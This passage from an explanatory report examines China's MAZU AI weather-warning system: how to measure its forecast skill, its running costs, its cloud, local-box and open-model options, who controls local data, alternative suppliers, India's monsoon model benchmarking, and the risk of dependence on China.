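Time is a bigger obstacle, because dangerous weather is rare. Suppose a country has 25 days of very heavy rain in a season and MAZU predicts 15 of them, or 60 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be from about 40 to 80 per cent. After eight such seasons, with 120 of 200 days predicted, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. Readings from many stations help, though ten gauges under the same storm don't count as ten separate tests. Comparing two forecasting systems directly on the same days can give a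 clear answer sooner.

The effect on deaths would take longest to measure, since one severe flood can kill more people than years of small ones. CMA and its partners could make it easier to measure by recording losses, lead times and false alarms for a few seasons before a new system starts. China has promised to bring MAZU to 30 countries, and there is still time to collect those records in most of them.

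## Who pays for it and who controls it

In July 2025, CMA donated MAZU-Urban to Djibouti and Mongolia, MAZU's first users abroad (Zhou, 2025, *Nation shares early warning weather system with world*). But a warning system also needs money every year, and a government that relies on a donated one has to know who will provide that money and what it would lose if China withdrew.

### The cost of running a model and the cost of everything else

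Niu told Sixth Tone that AI saves money mainly on routine forecasts. A country that adopts a trained model also avoids paying to train it and build the datasets, because the developers have already paid for both. The country still has to pay for computers, weather stations and forecasters.

The budget below is invented, except for the cost of running the model, which is based on a country running AIFS every day at the prices the climate centre in Kenya paid.

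| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 50 AI forecasts a day | $15,000 |
| Upkeep of 50 automatic weather stations, at $2,000 each | $100,000 |
| Five forecasters, at $8,000 each | $40,000 |
| Total | $155,000 |

Even if the model cost nothing to run, the total would fall by only about 10 per cent. The budget includes five forecasters because staffing a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, and four people working 40 hours each cover only 160.

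### Equipment and upkeep

China seems to pay for most of the equipment, but the published accounts contain little about upkeep. Djibouti's upgraded system uses phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can scan a storm faster than a turning dish, according to Xinhua's *China hands over upgraded MAZU early warning solution to Djibouti* (2026). Xinhua does not say who will maintain the radar, although radars need regular repairs and specialist staff.

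The terms for Sri Lanka are equally unclear. Xinhua reports that CMA and WMO promoted the project together and that Chinese engineers will keep adapting the system after delivery, but it does not say who paid for the hardware or how long the support will last. China also gives weather equipment outside MAZU. In June 2026 it donated meteorological and computing equipment to Madagascar, according to People's Daily Online's *China donates meteorological equipment to Madagascar to strengthen weather forecasting capabilities* (2026).

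Sri Lanka's box will be about five years old in 2031, when China's five-year pledge to bring MAZU to 30 countries ends. Computers of that age often need replacing. A government that accepts a box could ask for a written commitment on spare parts, repairs and software updates, with an end date, so that it can budget for upkeep after that date.

### Training places and a prize

China has been more specific about training. In October 2025 Chen promised 2,000 short-term training places, 100 degree scholarships and 50 visiting scholar posts over the next three years. China had already offered roughly the same numbers of training places and scholarships in its action plan for 2025 to 2027, so this is probably the same offer with a later end date.

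Nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 developing countries and regions have trained in China since 2024, Chen told China Daily. That is fewer than ten per country, on average. Staff also leave. If a weather service has ten trained people and loses 15 per cent of them each year, the number left after five years is

10 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 4.4

That is too few people to staff one desk around the clock, so the benefits of the training will last longer if trainees can teach their colleagues. Xinhua reports that Ethiopia's weather service plans to share its experience of MAZU with other African services.

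The only detailed funding figures are for a separate award, which Xinhua calls a scholarship and China News Service calls the MAZU Prize. The Chinese scientist Xu Jianmin started it by donating 10,000 Swiss francs, about 87,000 yuan, that he had received from an international meteorology prize. According to Southeast Net, the city of Putian later added 2 million yuan and the Bank of China added 1.5 million, about half a million dollars in total. The first three winners came from Pakistan, Jordan and Nepal.

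The award goes to visiting researchers and to forecasters in developing countries. It recognises international exchanges, better early warnings and work that promotes local adoption of MAZU. This gives forecasters a small incentive to favour MAZU over other systems. A weather service that compares MAZU with a rival should therefore choose evaluators who have not received the award and are not candidates for it.

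### Cloud, box or download

A country can use Chinese forecasts in three ways, and each leaves it dependent on different things.

The simplest way is to view them on the cloud platform. Simplice Tchinda Tazo, who heads Cameroon's weather service, told Xinhua that cloud access makes MAZU easier to adopt for countries with few observations and little computing power. Liu reports that CMA's National Meteorological Information Center has set up permanent nodes in Singapore and Cairo to improve access. These are servers closer to users, so data travel a shorter distance. But hosting a server in Cairo doesn't give Egypt control of the service, and users anywhere lose access if their connection fails or CMA closes their account.

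The second way is to install equipment locally. At the launch of the all-in-one box in November 2026, a CCTV reporter compared it to a carry-on suitcase and said it weighed about 20 kg and needed only electricity and a network connection to use China's cloud system. Without a connection, the box can still process local observations and forecast the next few hours, according to Global Times, but forecasts for the coming days need recent data from the rest of the world.

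A local box can greatly reduce downtime. If the internet fails 5 per cent of the time, a service that uses only the cloud is down for 438 hours a year. Adding a box that fails 2 per cent of the time would reduce this to about 9 hours (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 per cent of the year), if the failures are independent. But a cyclone can cut the internet and the electricity together, so the real benefit is smaller when people most need warnings. A generator and a satellite link would help.

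In the third arrangement, a country downloads an open model and runs it itself. The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) has released Fengqing this way. The announcement on its website describes the runnable model and its inference code (the program that produces forecasts with the trained network) as "fully open-sourced". Users download them from GitHub, which the American company Microsoft owns. Once a weather service has saved a copy, neither CMA nor GitHub can switch it off.

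The announcement does not cover the training data or the program that trained the network. A country can therefore run and test Fengqing, but may find it hard to retrain the model on local rainfall. The release also doesn't include the cloud platform. Before building a public service on Fengqing, a government would need to check that the licence allows it.

| | Cloud platform | Local box | Open model |
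|---|---|---|---|
| If the connection fails | The service stops | Short-range work continues, but global data soon go out of date | The model still runs, but it has no new starting state |
| If China withdraws | Access ends | Existing software may continue, but updates and repairs stop | The saved copy still works with another centre's starting state |
| If local money runs out | The platform stays online, but the country may lack staff to use it | Broken parts stay broken | Nobody runs or repairs the computers |
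| Who holds local data | CMA, if the country uploads them | The country, unless the box sends them to the cloud | The country |

The open model gives a country the most control but requires the most skill. A small weather service could reasonably start with the cloud, add a box where the internet is unreliable, and train a few people to run an open model as a backup.

### Who holds the local data

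A forecaster who only views the cloud platform reveals little more than which products they look at. Control over data matters more when a country adds its own information. Liu does not say, for example, where the platform stores Pakistan's radar and satellite observations or who may reuse them.

Many countries already exchange basic weather observations through WMO, so a temperature reading is rarely sensitive, but a list of care homes in a flood zone or the hours when strong wind closes a port may be. Sharing data can also benefit both sides, because observations from regions with few stations improve global forecasts, including China's. A country with such data therefore has something to offer in negotiations.

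CMA and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have jointly issued the Measures for AI Applications in Meteorology, but the rules' effect abroad is uncertain. Chen writes that they govern access to AI and its use, with attention to the law, intellectual property and personal data, while encouraging innovation. He also says that, within China, the warning system estimates crowds only from anonymous, combined data from mobile-phone masts. Chen does not say whether the rules protect data that a foreign weather service uploads, so its government would need an agreement on where CMA may store the data, who may see them and when CMA must delete them.

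### Other suppliers

A weather service that gets other countries' forecasts directly from their producers, as well as through MAZU's cloud platform, would still receive them if it lost access to MAZU.

ECMWF has released AIFS as an open model, and even Niu's group in Shanghai relies on it. Google has released GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. Other American options include Nvidia's FourCastNet, Microsoft's Aurora and the public forecasts from the US weather service's physics-based global model.

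WMO supports national services rather than selling them a system. It leads a pilot project on AI forecasts for the next few hours, according to its *AI in Disaster Resilience*. Many of MAZU's users have the most difficulty forecasting this period because they have little radar.

None of these replaces all of MAZU. An open model comes without a team to install it, a way to send warnings in Arabic, or training for the night shift. A country that chooses one must find or pay for the rest.

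### How India chose its models

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon rains would reach them. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that guided the choice of models. Most of the researchers work at American universities, so India had outside help, but they checked the forecasts against Indian rain gauges and designed the tests around a decision Indian farmers face.

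The farmers needed to know when to plant, because seeds that sprout after a brief early shower may die before steady rain arrives. Much of India's farming depends on a single rainy season of about four months, but most public forecasts gave only the date when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the southern tip of the country.

1. The researchers defined the local start of the monsoon as the first five-day rainy period typical of that place's wet season. The usual definition also rules out a dry spell in the following 30 days. Checking this would have required forecasts 30 days longer, so they used a condition based on the normal date in Kerala instead.
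2. They took the average date in past years as a baseline. A model that can't beat this date gives farmers no new information.
3. They ran the models on past years and compared the forecasts with rain gauges. They counted the average error in days, the missed starts and the false alarms, because a false alarm can cost a farmer the crop.

The monsoon starts only once a year in each place, so 2019 to 2024 provided just six starts. To add 14 more seasons, the researchers also ran the open models on 1965 to 1978, before the training data for most of the AI models began in 1979. The starting states for those earlier years are less accurate because weather satellites provided little data then.

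In the core monsoon zone, which covers much of central India, most models beat the baseline by about two days in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than the baseline. ECMWF's physics-based model and Google's GenCast had some skill up to about three weeks ahead. No model was best in every region and on every measure, and most gave probabilities that were too high.

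The ministry's project used AIFS and NeuralGCM, partly because of these results and partly for practical reasons. It blended the two models, corrected the probabilities and sent them by text message. In the unusual 2025 season, the monsoon reached southern India very early, then stalled for more than two weeks. In forecasts that started on 20 May, both models had predicted the early rain and the pause. This was a difficult test, but it was only one season, and accurate dates alone don't show that farmers harvested more.

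A MAZU user could test Fengqing in the same way, because CMA has released the model. Fengshun would be harder to test. It follows the design of FuXi-S2S, the only model in the Indian study that its developers had not made public. Masiwal and colleagues had only three years of FuXi-S2S forecasts from outside the training period, and they could not tell whether the model's poor probabilities came from a fault in the ensemble or from the small number of cases. CMA could avoid this problem by releasing Fengshun or giving its partners a long archive of past forecasts.

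India also had advantages that many of MAZU's users lack, including rainfall records from long before 1979. A country with 20 years of measurements could still compare models, but it would have fewer seasons outside the models' training data to test them on.

### A public good or a source of dependence?

Supporters describe MAZU as a service to the world. In *Secretary-General*, Guterres (2026) told the Shanghai weather forum that MAZU showed "one of the clearest ways AI can serve humanity". Xinhua reports that he also praised China's work with other developing countries on tools that use local data and let each country issue its own warnings, calling it the kind of cooperation the world needs. Zhang Xingying, CMA's head of international cooperation, told China Daily that the aim was to "co-build a public safety solution for the long run". A WMO official similarly told CCTV that partners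 help to build the system rather than merely receive it.

Masiwal and colleagues cite research showing that one-day forecasts in some low-income countries have been worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones. A free system with training is a considerable benefit to a weather service in that position, even if another country controls part of the system.

Chen also told China Daily that MAZU marks China's shift towards being a "provider of global public goods". In economics, a public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. MAZU's cloud forecasts meet the first condition as long as the servers have enough capacity, but they fail the second because CMA can refuse or cancel an account. A box serves only the country that has it. The downloadable version of Fengqing comes closest to Chen's description, because any number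 of countries can keep a copy.

Two arguments for caution concern AI forecasting in general rather than MAZU itself. Masiwal and colleagues argue that open models could let poorer countries "autonomously generate multi-model, ensemble forecasts". A country that only views another government's forecasts doesn't gain that ability. WMO argues that people trust warnings from public institutions that know the local risks and answer to the community, so it wants AI to "enhance that public service mission, not bypass it". MAZU could meet both concerns if each country's weather service makes the decisions and can keep operating without China.

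Political influence is harder to assess. Chen openly links MAZU to China's role in global governance, and President Xi announced the pledge to 30 countries in a speech about AI governance. Gaining influence by providing a useful service is ordinary diplomacy. It becomes a problem if a government feels unable to disagree with China for fear of losing its warnings during cyclone season. There is no evidence that China has used MAZU in this way.

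The risk depends on how quickly a country could switch to another system. If a weather service needed six months to replace MAZU, losing access just before the cyclone season could leave it without a full system until the season was over. Forecasters who already use a second system every week could switch within a day. Daily FT reported that Sri Lanka is also planning a nationwide warning system with India, which may give it such a backup.
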